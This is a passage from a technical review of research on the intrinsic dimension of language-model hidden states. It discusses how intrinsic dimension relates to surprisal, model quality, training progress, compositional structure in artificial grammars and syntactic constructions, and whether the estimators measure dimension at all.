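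The texts themselves differ more. The Pile includes computer code and other technical material as well as ordinary prose, so its prompts probably cover a wider range of surprisal, and a narrower range weakens a correlation. If the relationship is linear and the correlation is 0.6, halving the spread of surprisal reduces it to about 0.35. Discarding texts with a PHDim outside 2 to 18 may also have weakened the correlation. Pedashenko and colleagues report that broken output from weaker models falls outside the normal range, with very low values for text that loops and very high ones for disconnected fragments. Looping text is easy to predict and disconnected text is hard to predict, so ID and surprisal would correspond most clearly in these cases.

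Machine-written text could weaken the correlation further. Models tend to choose probable words, so their texts generally have lower surprisal than human ones, while the ID of texts by recent models is similar to that of human texts. For example, a collection might be half human and half machine-written, with the same distribution of ID and a correlation of 0.5 within each half. If the average surprisals of the two halves are two standard deviations apart, the correlation across the whole collection is only 0.35. It would reach zero only if the machine-written texts also had an average ID one standard deviation higher. Earlier research cited by Pedashenko and colleagues found lower IDs in texts by early GPT models, so mixing the two kinds of text probably can't account for the whole difference.

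One of their experiments also suggests a positive relationship. They had two versions of Qwen3-8B write texts for 1,000 prompts at ten temperatures from 0.2 to 2. Raising the temperature makes the model choose improbable words more often, so the text becomes less predictable. ID rose with temperature in both versions. In the base model it rose steeply up to 0.8 and then levelled off, and the team attributes the steep part to repetitive loops at low temperatures. The version tuned to follow instructions did not loop, but its ID still rose almost in a straight line.

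The evidence for a positive correlation is currently stronger. It comes from texts of equal length, four models and several estimators, whereas the contrary evidence is a scatter plot with an ambiguous length correction. But the correlation may hold mainly between different kinds of text, such as code and fiction, and be weak among texts of the same kind.

Vocabulary could also be a common cause, since repeated words are easier to predict and lower the ID. It would probably explain only part of the link. In Gemma, word variety correlates with ID at 0.47. If we guess that it also correlates with surprisal at 0.5, controlling for word variety reduces a correlation of 0.6 between ID and surprisal to 0.48.

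Running both collections through the same model would settle most of this. One would cut every text to the same number of tokens, compute its average surprisal, and estimate ID at the top layer with PHDim, TLE and GRIDE. If PHDim correlates with surprisal on the Pile prompts but not on the other collection, the difference in results comes from the texts. If GRIDE correlates with surprisal on both collections and PHDim on neither, it comes from the estimator. Repeating the calculation within each genre, separately for human and machine-written texts and with lexical diversity held constant, would show whether ID follows predictability or only the kind of text and how often it repeats words.

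## Do better language models have higher- or lower-dimensional representations?

The few studies that compare models disagree, partly because they measure different layers. Among five models of about 7 billion parameters, those with lower surprisal tended to have a higher maximum ID, but the tendency is weak and may be due to chance. Among six Llama models answering multiple-choice questions, the more accurate ones tended to have a lower ID in the last layer. Within a single model, ID rises early in training and sometimes falls later, while prediction keeps improving.

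### Five models and three corpora

Cheng, Doimo and colleagues compared OPT-6.7b, Pythia-6.9B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and OLMo-7B. All five have 32 layers and 4,096 coordinates per representation, so width can't explain differences in their IDs. The texts were 20-token passages from WikiText, the Pile and BookCorpus, a collection of novels. For each model and corpus, the team estimated corpus-level ID at every layer with GRIDE, took the maximum across layers, and computed the model's average surprisal.

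Across the 15 pairs of model and corpus, surprisal and maximum ID had a rank correlation of −0.46 (p = 0.09), which the team calls a marginal tendency. Taken at face value, the correlation links better prediction to higher ID, the opposite of the 2023 result for corpora in OPT. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.80 to 0.10, and it would be wider if it accounted for the 15 pairs coming from only five models. With five independent items, only a perfect rank correlation is significant at the 5% level.

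The team found a stronger correlation between surprisal and the layer where the ID peak begins. Surprisal was higher when the peak began later (ρ = 0.65, p = 0.01). The team defined the end of the peak as the layer where the fall after the maximum begins to level off, and the start as the layer on the way up where ID is about equally high. In four of the models, ID starts to climb steeply around layer 6 or 7 and has mostly come down by layer 20. In OPT, the peak lasts from about layer 17 to layer 23.

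Probing results suggest why an early peak might help. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of a text from one layer's representations. Probes for surface properties, such as sentence length, became less accurate through the peak. Probes for two swapped words, two clauses in the wrong order, or an out-of-place noun or verb reached their best or near-best accuracy within the peak. If the model finishes analyzing the sentence there, an early peak leaves more layers for predicting the next word. The evidence is correlational, and the team proposes removing layers or constraining their dimension to test for a causal link.

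OPT may account for much of the 0.65 correlation. Each model's peak began at nearly the same layer for all three corpora, so the 15 onsets are close to five values repeated three times. OPT's peak began about ten layers later than the others'. If OPT also had the three highest surprisals, the correlation would be 0.48 even if onset and surprisal were unrelated among the other 12 pairs. OPT is an older model that encodes word order differently from the other four, and its late peak and its surprisal could both result from how Meta built and trained it. However, *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* provides some independent support for the finding, as it also reports earlier peaks in models that perform well, using multiple-choice questions and a different set of models.

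Two measurement problems affect the comparison of maximum IDs in particular. Unless the average surprisals are corrected for the tokenizer, they favour Mistral over Llama 3, because Mistral's smaller vocabulary (32,000 tokens against about 128,000) splits text into more pieces. The neighbourhood scale also differed between models (16 or 32 for OPT, 64 or 128 for Mistral), and Osman and colleagues found that the level of ID depends on scale, whereas the peak in the middle layers is fairly stable. The onset of the peak is therefore probably a safer basis for comparing models than its height.

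### Opposite signs within and between models

A negative correlation across models would not contradict a positive one across corpora. Here is a constructed example with two models and three corpora.

| Corpus | Model A: surprisal | Model A: ID | Model B: surprisal | Model B: ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3 | 10 | 1 | 16 |
| Medium | 4 | 12 | 2 | 18 |
| Hard | 5 | 14 | 3 | 20 |

Within each model, harder corpora have a higher ID, with a correlation of exactly 1. But B predicts every corpus better than A and has a higher ID on each one, so the correlation across all six points is −0.38, or −0.41 using ranks. Real models could show the same pattern if harder text needs more dimensions in any model and a better model also represents more about every text.

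Readers can't check from the published results whether the five real models follow this pattern. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues plot the 15 points and report the pooled correlation, but they don't report the correlation within each model or list the surprisals.

The results they do report suggest that the pattern might even be the reverse. BookCorpus had the lowest ID in all five models. The team suggests that this is because its text, novels in lower case, is the least similar to the models' training data, which would probably also make it hard to predict. If BookCorpus had the highest surprisal in a model, the rank correlation within that model would be −1 or −0.5, depending on the order of the other two corpora. The differences between models may also fit the reverse pattern, since OPT and Pythia had the highest IDs and are older and generally weaker than Llama 3 and Mistral.

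The pooled correlation can then be negative even though the better model has the lower ID. Suppose a weak model has surprisals of 4, 5 and 6 on three corpora and IDs of 20, 17 and 14, while a strong model has surprisals of 3, 4 and 5 and IDs of 19, 16 and 13. The strong model has the lower ID on every corpus, yet the pooled correlation is −0.73. The correlation of −0.46 is therefore weak evidence about differences between models, even setting aside its p-value, because differences between the corpora could have produced it.

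The 15 surprisals would be easy to recompute because the code and corpora are public. But three corpora are too few to determine the sign of the correlation within a model, since two unrelated rankings of three items agree perfectly one time in six. Running the 28 corpora of the 2023 study through all five models would give a usable correlation for each model.

### One model over time, and one family at several sizes

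Successive versions of one model share a tokenizer, an architecture and training data, which removes most of these problems. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues estimated ID in Pythia-6.9B at several points between training step 512 and the last step, 143,000. It grew at every layer, and the peak became more pronounced. Surprisal falls as training proceeds, so in this model a higher ID accompanied better prediction. For the earliest version, they used a scale of 4 on two of the corpora, against 32 or 64 later. A smaller scale tends to inflate estimates, so using one early is unlikely to have created the growth.

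The peak was also higher in larger Pythia models. On WikiText it rose considerably from 2.8 to 6.9 billion parameters and much less from 6.9 to 12 billion. Larger Pythia models generally predict better, but their representations also have more coordinates (2,560, 4,096 and 5,120), so this comparison can't separate the effect of model quality from that of width.

Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2023), in *The Shape of Learning*, found that in other models ID rose sharply early in training and then declined. They followed four sizes of Bloom (a multilingual model), from 560 million to 7 billion parameters, as well as Pythia-2.8B and TinyLlama-1.1B, and averaged TwoNN estimates over all layers. They note that performance kept improving as ID declined.

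The two studies differ in several ways that could explain this. Razzhigaev and colleagues mixed tokens from across English Wikipedia in batches of at least 4,096, whereas the other team used only the last token of each passage. An average over layers can also fall while the peak keeps rising. Or the larger Pythia model may have needed more training, since all the models in the family saw the same 300 billion or so tokens and one with more parameters might reach the turning point later.

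They also found that models of equal size can differ considerably in ID. TinyLlama-1.1B had a higher ID than Bloom-1.1B, both at its highest point and at the end of training. Its developers trained it on 3 trillion tokens, nearly nine times as many as Bloom's. However, TinyLlama's representations also have more coordinates, and its architecture is different, so the extra training may not be the reason for its higher ID.

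Du and Tanaka-Ishii found a third pattern when they measured the correlation dimension of models' predictions. This quantity is related to the ID of the last layer but is not an estimate of it. They compared pretrained models from several families on articles from the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, and the dimension settled near 6.5 as perplexity fell. If the ID of hidden states also settled, it could distinguish a poor model from a good one but would hardly help to rank good ones.

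The same researchers also produced a rise and fall in dimension without any training, by varying how many preceding tokens a trained model could use. In three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, the dimension rose from about 3 to about 8 as the context grew to 32 tokens, then fell to around 6.5 with longer contexts. More context generally makes the next token easier to predict, so the dimension can rise or fall as prediction improves. The researchers suggest that a little context lets the model distinguish more situations, and further context lets it treat some of the differences as redundant.

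### The last layer in multiple-choice tests

The evidence that better models have a lower ID comes mainly from the last layer. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* gave multiple-choice questions to 28 open models and examined the position just before the answer letter. It then correlated ID in the last layer with accuracy, first across six Llama models and then across all models that did better than a simple baseline.

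The first and third columns of numbers below are the published rank correlations. The middle column gives the correlations from the first column, recalculated from the published accuracies and IDs without Llama 3 8B Instruct.

| Test | Six Llama models | Without Llama 3 8B Instruct | All models above the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (sentiment) | −0.94 | −0.90 | −0.66 |
| Rotten Tomatoes (sentiment) | −0.77 | −0.60 | −0.80 |
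| AG News (topic) | −0.77 | −0.60 | −0.12 |
| COPA (cause and effect) | −0.54 | −0.20 | −0.18 |
| MMLU, other subjects | −0.41 | 0.05 | −0.18 |
| MMLU, science and technology | −0.37 | 0.10 | −0.21 |
| MMLU, humanities | −0.26 | 0.30 | −0.29 |
| MMLU, social sciences | −0.14 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

On a ninth test, of causal reasoning about everyday activities, the published correlations were −0.49 for the Llama models and −0.71 for all models above the baseline.

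Every correlation in the Llama column is negative, but with six models, only the one for SST2 is statistically significant. Llama 3 8B Instruct has the highest accuracy and the lowest ID on all eight tests. Without it, four of the eight correlations, all for MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, turn slightly or moderately positive. The correlations for the two sentiment tests and AG News are more robust.

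Last-layer ID can be very misleading. Mistral 7B answered 68% of the social science questions correctly with an ID of 22.9, while Llama 3 8B Instruct answered 70% correctly with an ID of 13.6. The researchers call last-layer ID a "very weak" proxy for how well a model generalises, and say that the correlation disappears once they include all models above the baseline. Their description is fair for the MMLU results, but it understates the three correlations between −0.66 and −0.80.

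This study and the one on surprisal measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. Each transformer layer adds updates to a token's representation, and the last-layer figures describe only the final update. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues measured the whole representation at the layer where its ID was highest. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) finds that models trained to predict the next token expand their representations over the layers and then contract them strongly in the last one. A better model could therefore have a higher peak ID and a lower ID in the last layer.

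The task also matters. Every question ends with "Answer:", and the correct next token is one of two or four letters. A model choosing between A and B needs little more than a single number there, so a low ID could mean that it has settled on an answer. Passages of ordinary text end in different words, and thousands of tokens may come next. The measures of success also differ. Accuracy counts a correct answer fully whether the model gave it a probability of 51% or 99%, while surprisal distinguishes the two.

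The same study also varied performance while holding the model fixed, by adding solved examples to the prompt. This lowered last-layer ID across the 28 models. The researchers gave Pythia models up to 50 examples of arithmetic problems, and accuracy generally rose as ID fell. The pattern was clearest in the larger models, although the 2.8-billion-parameter version was an exception, and some smaller models became less accurate after a certain number of examples. Differences in training can't explain these results, because each model is compared with itself. But the prompts also change. If every question comes with the same examples, the prompts become more alike, which might lower ID regardless of whether the model gets better at arithmetic.

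### Training as lossy compression

In *Learning Is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) offer an account of why representations might expand before they contract. They treat training as lossy compression, in which the model gradually discards information about its input that doesn't help predict what follows. They start from the information bottleneck, a theory that predicts two phases, in which representations first gain information about the output and then lose irrelevant information about the input.

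They measure mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If *X* is the input, *Y* the text that follows and *Z* the representation, they call *I*(*X*;*Z*) complexity and *I*(*Y*;*Z*) expressivity. How well a model compresses is the ratio

$$\text{optimality} = \frac{I(Y;Z)}{I(X;Z)}$$

which approaches 1 when everything the representation keeps about the input is useful for prediction. Whole contexts are too varied to count, so *X* and *Y* are single tokens or short sequences of up to four.

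These results describe how widely the representations spread over different directions, not their ID. The method scales every representation to length 1, draws 100 random directions, and assigns each representation to them in proportions that depend on how closely it points in each direction. The entropy of the average assignment is higher when the representations are more spread out. Points evenly spaced around a circle spread widely but have an ID of 1. Points packed in a tiny ball can have an ID in the thousands even though they all point in nearly the same direction, which makes their entropy about as low as a single point's. A fall in complexity during training therefore doesn't imply a fall in ID.

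During training, the representations in OLMo 2 7B first gained information about the following text, then began to lose information about the input around when the loss levelled off. The 32-billion-parameter version did the same. The representations in the 1-billion-parameter version also completed the first phase, but afterwards they lost little information about the input and moved slowly away from the optimum.

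Conklin and colleagues also compared the representations of 47 fully trained open models with the models' average scores on six benchmarks. At the level of single tokens, the scores had a rank correlation of 0.52 with optimality, −0.38 with complexity and only 0.08 with expressivity alone. They calculated these information measures on ordinary web text, so the result doesn't depend on having seen the benchmark questions. The scores correlated most strongly (0.76) with how much information the representations contain about which of two answers people preferred. Many of the 47 models are related, so all these correlations are less certain than they would be with 47 independent models.

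Their results for Pythia may help explain the conflicting findings on ID during training. The 1.4-billion-parameter model expanded and then compressed, but the 6.9-billion-parameter model was still expanding late in training. Conklin and colleagues conclude that the larger model is undertrained, since Pythia models were trained on only about 7.5% as much text as OLMo 2 1B. This fits the steady growth of ID in Pythia-6.9B and its eventual decline in Pythia-2.8B if ID and their measure of information move together, which nobody has tested in these models. If so, the correlation between ID and surprisal across a group of models would depend on how far each model is through training. Better models would have a higher ID if most of the group were still expanding, and a lower one if most were already compressing.

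Model size also matters, as the different behaviour of the small OLMo 2 model shows, but there is little evidence on how it relates to ID. The correlation between surprisal and maximum ID comes from five models of 6.5 to 8 billion parameters, and none of the ID estimates in these comparisons comes from a model with more than 13 billion. The strongest current models are closed, so outside researchers cannot obtain the hidden states needed to extend the comparison to them.

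## Does dimension reflect compositional structure or surface variety?

Intrinsic dimension (ID) seems to reflect both compositional structure and surface variety. In artificial sentences, ID and the size of the compressed text both rise with the number of words one can choose independently, which makes the two explanations hard to separate. Sets of sentences that use the same words in different constructions also differ in ID, which is better evidence that structure matters.

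Lee and colleagues kept the models fixed and controlled the text by generating sentences from a small grammar. They wanted to vary compositionality, the way the meaning of a phrase follows from the meanings of its parts and the rules for combining them. They treat compositionality as a property of a whole collection of sentences, which is more compositional if its words combine more freely.

### An artificial grammar

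Every sentence has the same 17-word pattern, as in "The good French baker feeds the tiny smooth red owl then hugs the tall acceptable Thai surgeon". The words "the" and "then" never change. Every other position is a slot filled from its own list of 50 words, such as qualities, nationalities, jobs or actions. Lee and colleagues count 12 slots, the number used here, although their printed template has 13.

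Tying adjacent slots together makes a collection less compositional. With slots tied in threes, "strong Thai doctor" and "calm French teacher" can both occur, but "strong French doctor" cannot, because choosing one of the three words fixes the other two. Each slot still uses its 50 words equally often, so word frequencies stay the same.

| Slots tied together | Independent choices | Possible sentences | Bits to specify a sentence |
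|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (none tied) | 12 | 2.4 × 10²⁰ | 67.7 |
| 2 | 6 | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ | 33.9 |
| 3 | 4 | 6.25 million | 22.6 |
| 4 | 3 | 125,000 | 16.9 |

Lee and colleagues also made a shuffled version of each collection, with the words of every sentence in random order. They drew five samples of 10,000 sentences from each of the resulting eight kinds of text. They ran the samples through seven Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, and kept the last token's representation at every layer. They estimated ID with TwoNN and linear dimension with PCA at the 99% threshold, and measured compressibility by gzip size.

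### More choices, higher dimension

In all nine models, both ID and linear dimension rose with the number of independent choices. This held for coherent and shuffled text, though ID rose much less for shuffled text. Shuffling lowered ID and raised linear dimension.

ID rises with the number of choices but does not equal it. In trained Pythia models, the ID of coherent text was about 25 higher with 12 choices than with three, so the ID with 12 choices must exceed 25. A crude calculation shows how 12 choices can give such a high estimate. Suppose that changing any word moves the representation the same distance, in a different direction for each change. In a sample of 10,000 sentences, a sentence's closest neighbours then share three or four of its 12 words. Because the two nearest are almost equally far away, the TwoNN formula gives a high dimension, about 45. Real representations are less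 regular, but the example shows why ID shouldn't be read as a count of the choices in a grammar.

Results for shorter sentences also count against that reading. Lee and colleagues built similar grammars for sentences of 5, 8, 11 and 15 words. Both dimensions rose with length but levelled off at around 11 words, even though the number of slots rises from nine in the 11-word template to 13 in the 17-word template.

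Linear dimension depended far more on model width than ID did. Across the Pythia models, each extra unit of width added 0.36 to 0.46 linear dimensions for coherent text and about 0.62 for shuffled text, with correlations above 0.99. ID stayed on the order of ten, with slopes close to zero.

But a slope close to zero can still matter when ID is small. For coherent text with 12 choices, the slope was 0.0023 per coordinate, which adds about nine dimensions between Pythia-410m (1,024 coordinates) and Pythia-12b (5,120). That slope was not statistically significant, but the slope of 0.0017 on 17-word passages from the Pile was highly significant. ID therefore seems to grow with width, although linear dimension grows hundreds of times faster.

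### The correlations with gzip

Lee and colleagues then averaged each dimension over the layers and correlated it with gzip size.

| Model | gzip size and ID (ρ) | gzip size and linear dimension (ρ) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14m | −0.20 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-70m | −0.06 | 0.47 |
| Pythia-160m | −0.20 | −0.50 |
| Pythia-410m | −0.05 | 0.96 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| Pythia-6.9b | 0.01 | 0.92 |
| Pythia-12b | 0.05 | 0.86 |
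| Llama 3 8B | −0.36 | 1.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.00 | 1.0 |

In seven of the nine models, linear dimension correlates with gzip size at 0.86 or more. None of the correlations with ID is significant.

Lee and colleagues traced the negative value for Pythia-160m to a few coordinates with unusually large values. On shuffled text, these coordinates account for so much of the variance in the intermediate layers that fewer than 50 directions cover 99% of it. Raising the threshold to 99.9% reduced the problem, but they kept 99% so that the models would be comparable. Linear dimension can thus depend on the scale of a few coordinates. *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (2026) raises this concern more generally and tests whether a count of linear components stays the same when one changes a model's internal coordinates but not its outputs.

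### A change early in training

Lee and colleagues also followed Pythia-410m, 1.4b and 6.9b through training. ID fell sharply before about step 1,000 of 143,000, and then the layers' IDs spread out again. At around the same step, the models' scores began to rise on seven benchmarks, including tests of common sense, school science and predicting the last word of a passage.

Linear dimension also changed near step 1,000, and both dimensions changed for shuffled text too, so the timing alone doesn't link the change in ID specifically to meaning. The gap in ID between text with 12 choices and text with three is more informative. Early in training, this gap existed for both coherent and shuffled text, so even a barely trained network preserves some of the variety of its input. From around step 1,000, the gap became small for shuffled text but settled at about 25 for coherent text. Linear dimension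 showed no such divergence. Lee and colleagues conclude that the models had begun to extract meaning, which shuffled sentences lack.

Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, offer a way to explain part of this without meaning. They used effective rank, a linear measure that needs no threshold. If *pᵢ* is the share of the variance along the *i*-th PCA direction, it is

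$$\exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)$$

In Pythia and OLMo 2 models, effective rank collapsed while the learning rate (the size of each training adjustment) was still increasing, then grew two- to threefold, and later contracted. Li and colleagues reproduced this sequence in a simple linear model that involves no language. The sequence required only that some outputs be more common than others and that the model have fewer internal dimensions than outputs.

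An abrupt early change in geometry therefore needn't mean that a model has learned syntax. The Pythia models were also trained on the same data in the same order, so a change at the same step in all three sizes could come from the training schedule. The linear model does not explain, however, why the gap in ID closed for shuffled text but not for coherent text. This difference remains the best evidence from training for Lee and colleagues' interpretation.

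### Form, meaning and the two pressures

Lee and colleagues interpret linear dimension as a measure of form (the variety of word sequences) and ID as a measure of meaning. Their explanation comes from *Predictive learning as a network mechanism for extracting low-dimensional latent space representations* (Recanatesi, Farrell and colleagues, 2021), a study of small networks that learn to predict what they will observe next.

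In their simplest example, 25 places form a five-by-five grid, and each place has its own random set of cards. The network receives the current cards and a move (north, south, east, west or stay) and has to predict the next cards. Nothing on the cards indicates where a place is, yet after training the network's internal vectors form a grid. The vector for place *s* and move *a* is

$$x_{s,a} = \tanh(w_s + w_a + b)$$

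where *w_s* and *w_a* are learned vectors for the place and the move, and *b* is a constant. Let *s′* be the place just north of *s*. Moving north from *s* and staying at *s′* lead to the same cards, and the network learns the same internal vector for both. This requires

$$w_{s'} - w_s = w_{\text{north}} - w_{\text{stay}}$$

The right-hand side is the same for every place, so a step north is the same shift everywhere. This arranges the places in a grid.

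In a larger example, an agent wanders through a square room while five sensors report the distance and colour of the walls. Each observation has 20 numbers but depends on only three variables, two for the agent's position and one for its direction. As the network learned to predict, its linear dimension rose while its ID fell or stayed level, and by the end of training linear dimension was about 3.5 times ID. Recanatesi and colleagues attribute the high linear dimension to the great variety of observations the network has to represent, which spreads its vectors over many linear directions. They attribute the low ID to the network also having to capture the few variables that determine what comes next, which keeps neighbouring vectors on a low-dimensional surface.

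A control experiment supports the role of prediction. Fifty small networks were trained to predict the next observation, and another 50 to reproduce the current one. The predictive networks had lower ID, and only they extracted a low-dimensional surface that encoded the agent's position.

By analogy, varied wording should raise a language model's linear dimension, and the regularities that help it predict text should keep its ID low. But the theory does not predict the result for shuffled text. In the room, the networks that did not extract the underlying variables had a higher ID. Shuffled sentences have much less structure to extract, so by the same reasoning their ID should be high, but Lee and colleagues found that it was low. To explain this, they need to assume that the model stops representing much of the variety in text it cannot interpret, which is plausible but not part of the theory.

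The linear measures differ too. Recanatesi and colleagues used the participation ratio. Lee and colleagues also tried it, but for coherent text it was lower than the ID, so the ratio of linear dimension to ID would be less than 1, compared with 3.5 for the network in the room. Lee and colleagues dismissed these values because the flat space that contains a curved surface can't have fewer dimensions than the surface, and noted that the participation ratio corresponded to only 60 to 80% of the variance. Their objection is reasonable, but it also means that the gap of two orders of magnitude between linear dimension and ID in language models depends on counting the many directions with very little variance.

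Those weak directions encode more than form. When Li and colleagues kept only the 50 strongest directions in the representations of Pythia-6.9B, its accuracy on multiple-choice science questions fell from 90% to 33%. When they removed those 50 and kept the rest, accuracy was 91%. Much of what the model needs to answer the questions must therefore lie in the weaker directions, which count toward linear dimension and which, under the form-and-meaning interpretation, reflect surface variety.

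### What pooling does to the gzip correlation

ID and gzip size rank the coherent collections in the same order, because more independent choices mean both a larger gzip file and a higher ID. The two rankings also match among the shuffled collections. Each reported correlation pools coherent and shuffled text, which hides this agreement because shuffling makes text harder to compress but lowers its ID. The near-zero correlation that results is the main evidence offered for the claim that ID ignores surface variety.

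The table below gives possible ranks for the eight collections by ID, from 1 (lowest) to 8 (highest). In case A, every shuffled collection has a lower ID than every coherent one. Case B is the same, except that the coherent collection with three choices has the lowest ID.

| Collection | gzip size | ID, case A | ID, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent, 3 choices | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Coherent, 4 choices | 2 | 6 | 6 |
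| Coherent, 6 choices | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| Coherent, 12 choices | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Shuffled, 3 choices | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Shuffled, 4 choices | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Shuffled, 6 choices | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Shuffled, 12 choices | 8 | 4 | 5 |

The rank correlation for *n* items is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where *dᵢ* is the difference between an item's two ranks. In case A, every difference is 4, so the squares add up to 128 and ρ is −0.52. In case B, they add up to 84 and ρ is exactly 0. If two coherent collections have a lower ID than all the shuffled ones, ρ is 0.43. The published values, from −0.36 to 0.05, are therefore about what one would expect even if ID followed gzip size perfectly within each kind of text.

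Other results from the same study show that the coefficient depends heavily on the data used to compute it. When Lee and colleagues pooled all five sentence lengths, ID correlated significantly with gzip size, at 0.5 to 0.6, in the three Pythia models they plotted. Longer sentences make larger files and have a higher ID, which raises the correlation. For the 17-word sentences alone, an appendix table gives 0.48 for Pythia-6.9b, while the main table gives 0.01. With only eight collections, a correlation must reach about 0.74 to be significant at the 5% level, so neither value is very informative.

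Without the pooled correlation, the only evidence for separating form from meaning is the comparison between coherent and shuffled text. Shuffling changes the final words as well as the meaning. A coherent sentence always ends in one of 50 job names, while a shuffled one can end in any of several hundred words, and Osman and colleagues found that the number of distinct final words can raise or lower ID by itself. Comparing the coherent collections with each other avoids this problem because they all have the same 50 final words, but in those comparisons compressibility and the number of choices change together. In single natural texts, too, ID tends to be higher when gzip compresses the text less well.

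### The same words in different constructions

To separate structure from surface variety, one needs texts that differ in structure and hardly at all in vocabulary. Baroni, Cheng and colleagues built such texts for *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension*, using English sentences with natural syntax, though often odd content. They tested Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B, OLMo 2 13B, Mistral 7B, Pythia-12B and Qwen 2.5 14B on three contrasts:

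- **Coordination and subordination.** Four clauses are joined by "and" or by "that", as in "Emily is complaining and the judge is writing" against "Emily is complaining that the judge is writing", but with two more clauses.
- **Right branching and centre embedding.** "The politicians advised the potters that were waiting" has its relative clause at the end. "The potters that the politicians advised were waiting" has it in the middle.
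- **Clear and ambiguous attachment.** In "The boy of the mother who gave birth got cold", only the mother can have given birth. If "friend" replaces "boy", it could be either person.

For each of the first two contrasts, they generated 50,000 sentence pairs and divided them into five sets of 10,000. The attachment sets had only 2,176 sentences each.

The first contrast is the most useful for studying surface variety. The two versions have the same nouns and verbs in the same order, and differ only in a conjunction that every sentence repeats three times. Their gzip sizes should be nearly equal, although nobody seems to have measured them. Both versions also have the same number of independent choices. Sentences in both versions end in a verb form such as "listening", drawn from the same list of verbs. Matching the final words matters because Osman and colleagues found that nouns had a higher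 ID than prepositions, but the order reversed when they gave both classes the same number of distinct words.

Here is the average surprisal per token, in natural units, with the simpler construction first.

| Model | Coordination → subordination | Right branching → centre embedding | Clear → ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 5.39 → 5.65 | 7.74 → 7.98 | 6.07 → 6.11 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 4.87 → 5.11 | 6.51 → 6.75 | 5.10 → 5.18 |
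| Pythia-12B | 4.77 → 5.14 | 6.66 → 7.06 | 5.37 → 5.39 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.86 → 7.62 | 10.35 → 10.58 | 6.79 → 6.90 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.87 → 5.22 | 6.86 → 7.00 | 5.50 → 5.58 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 4.77 → 5.05 | 6.44 → 6.61 | 5.13 → 5.17 |

All 18 differences are in the direction linguists would expect, and Baroni and colleagues report that every one is significant. But the difference for ambiguity is tiny in some models. In Pythia it is 0.02, no larger than the standard error of each average.

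The ID curves for coordination and subordination overlap in the early layers and separate at or just before the ID peak for ordinary text (considerably earlier in Qwen). From there on, subordination has a clearly higher ID in all six models, in agreement with surprisal. The difference is weaker with three clauses and slight or absent with two, so replacing a single "and" with "that" is not enough to produce a clear difference, and depth of nesting seems to matter.

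Another version, with "or", had a lower ID than the one with "that", but a higher ID than the one with "and" in five models. The team suggests that "or" is semantically richer because it introduces alternatives.

Centre embedding has higher ID than right branching up to roughly the ID peak, as surprisal would suggest. After the peak, the curves merge in two models, and right branching has the higher ID in the other four. ID therefore diverges from surprisal in the late layers, which are closest to the output and where one might expect the best agreement.

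The position of the last token may explain the reversal. ID is computed from the last token alone, while surprisal is averaged over the sentence. A right-branching sentence ends inside its relative clause, so its last token may still carry information about the nested structure. Another comparison, with simpler sentences such as "The politicians that were waiting advised the potters", supports this explanation. These sentences also have the relative clause in the middle, and their ID is not high after the peak. The centre-embedded sentences have higher ID throughout.

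These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that ID measures meaning. The right-branching and centre-embedded versions describe the same situation in almost the same words, so a collection of either version expresses the same range of meanings. If ID depended only on that range, the curves should coincide at every layer.

For attachment, the ambiguous sentences tend to have a slightly higher ID across the layers, and this difference has no clear relation to the peak. Surprisal differs in the same direction. This is the weakest of the three contrasts because the sets are small and the two versions use different nouns.

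ID and surprisal also diverge across the three datasets. In every model, the branching sentences have higher surprisal but lower ID than the coordinated and subordinated ones. The branching sentences are only eight words long, while the others are 18, and Baroni and colleagues note that maximum ID largely follows length. Short sentences give a model little context for prediction, which raises average surprisal, and they contain fewer words to vary, which probably lowers ID. A difference in ID between constructions is therefore meaningful only if the sentences are about equally long.

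Two further experiments suggest that the difference for subordination reflects how the models process the sentences. Baroni and colleagues first found each sentence's nearest neighbour among the coordinated versions and checked how near the matching sentence was among the subordinated versions. They then did the reverse. The neighbourhoods were very similar overall, but in five of the six models, from just before the ID peak onwards, neighbours among the coordinated sentences predicted neighbours among the subordinated ones less well than the other way round. This fits the difference in meaning, since "Emily is complaining that the judge is writing" also specifies what the complaint is about.

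They then removed one layer at a time and counted how often the model still predicted the same next token. Removing a layer generally changed more predictions for subordinated sentences than for coordinated ones. In four models, removing layers around the ID peak changed especially many predictions. Neither centre embedding nor ambiguity made a difference in this test, so the evidence that a higher ID accompanies extra processing is limited to subordination.

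## Do the estimates measure the dimension of the representations at all?

The estimates do not measure dimension in the strict mathematical sense, which concerns ever smaller neighbourhoods, because they come from distances between a few thousand widely spaced points. They may still describe how representations vary at those distances, but they also depend on the make-up of the sample. Schulte and Rügamer (2026) argue that common estimators do not track the true intrinsic dimension of neural representations, and Osman and colleagues (2026) show that changing only the variety of final words can raise or lower an estimate.

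### A theorem about layers

Schulte and Rügamer work mainly with the pointwise dimension, which TwoNN, MLE and GRIDE all target. Let μ(*B*(*x*, *r*)) be the probability that a randomly drawn representation lies within distance *r* of the point *x*. The pointwise dimension is

$$d(x) = \lim_{r \to 0} \frac{\log \mu(B(x, r))}{\log r}$$

If the probability shrinks like *r*³ as *r* goes to zero, for example, the dimension at *x* is 3.

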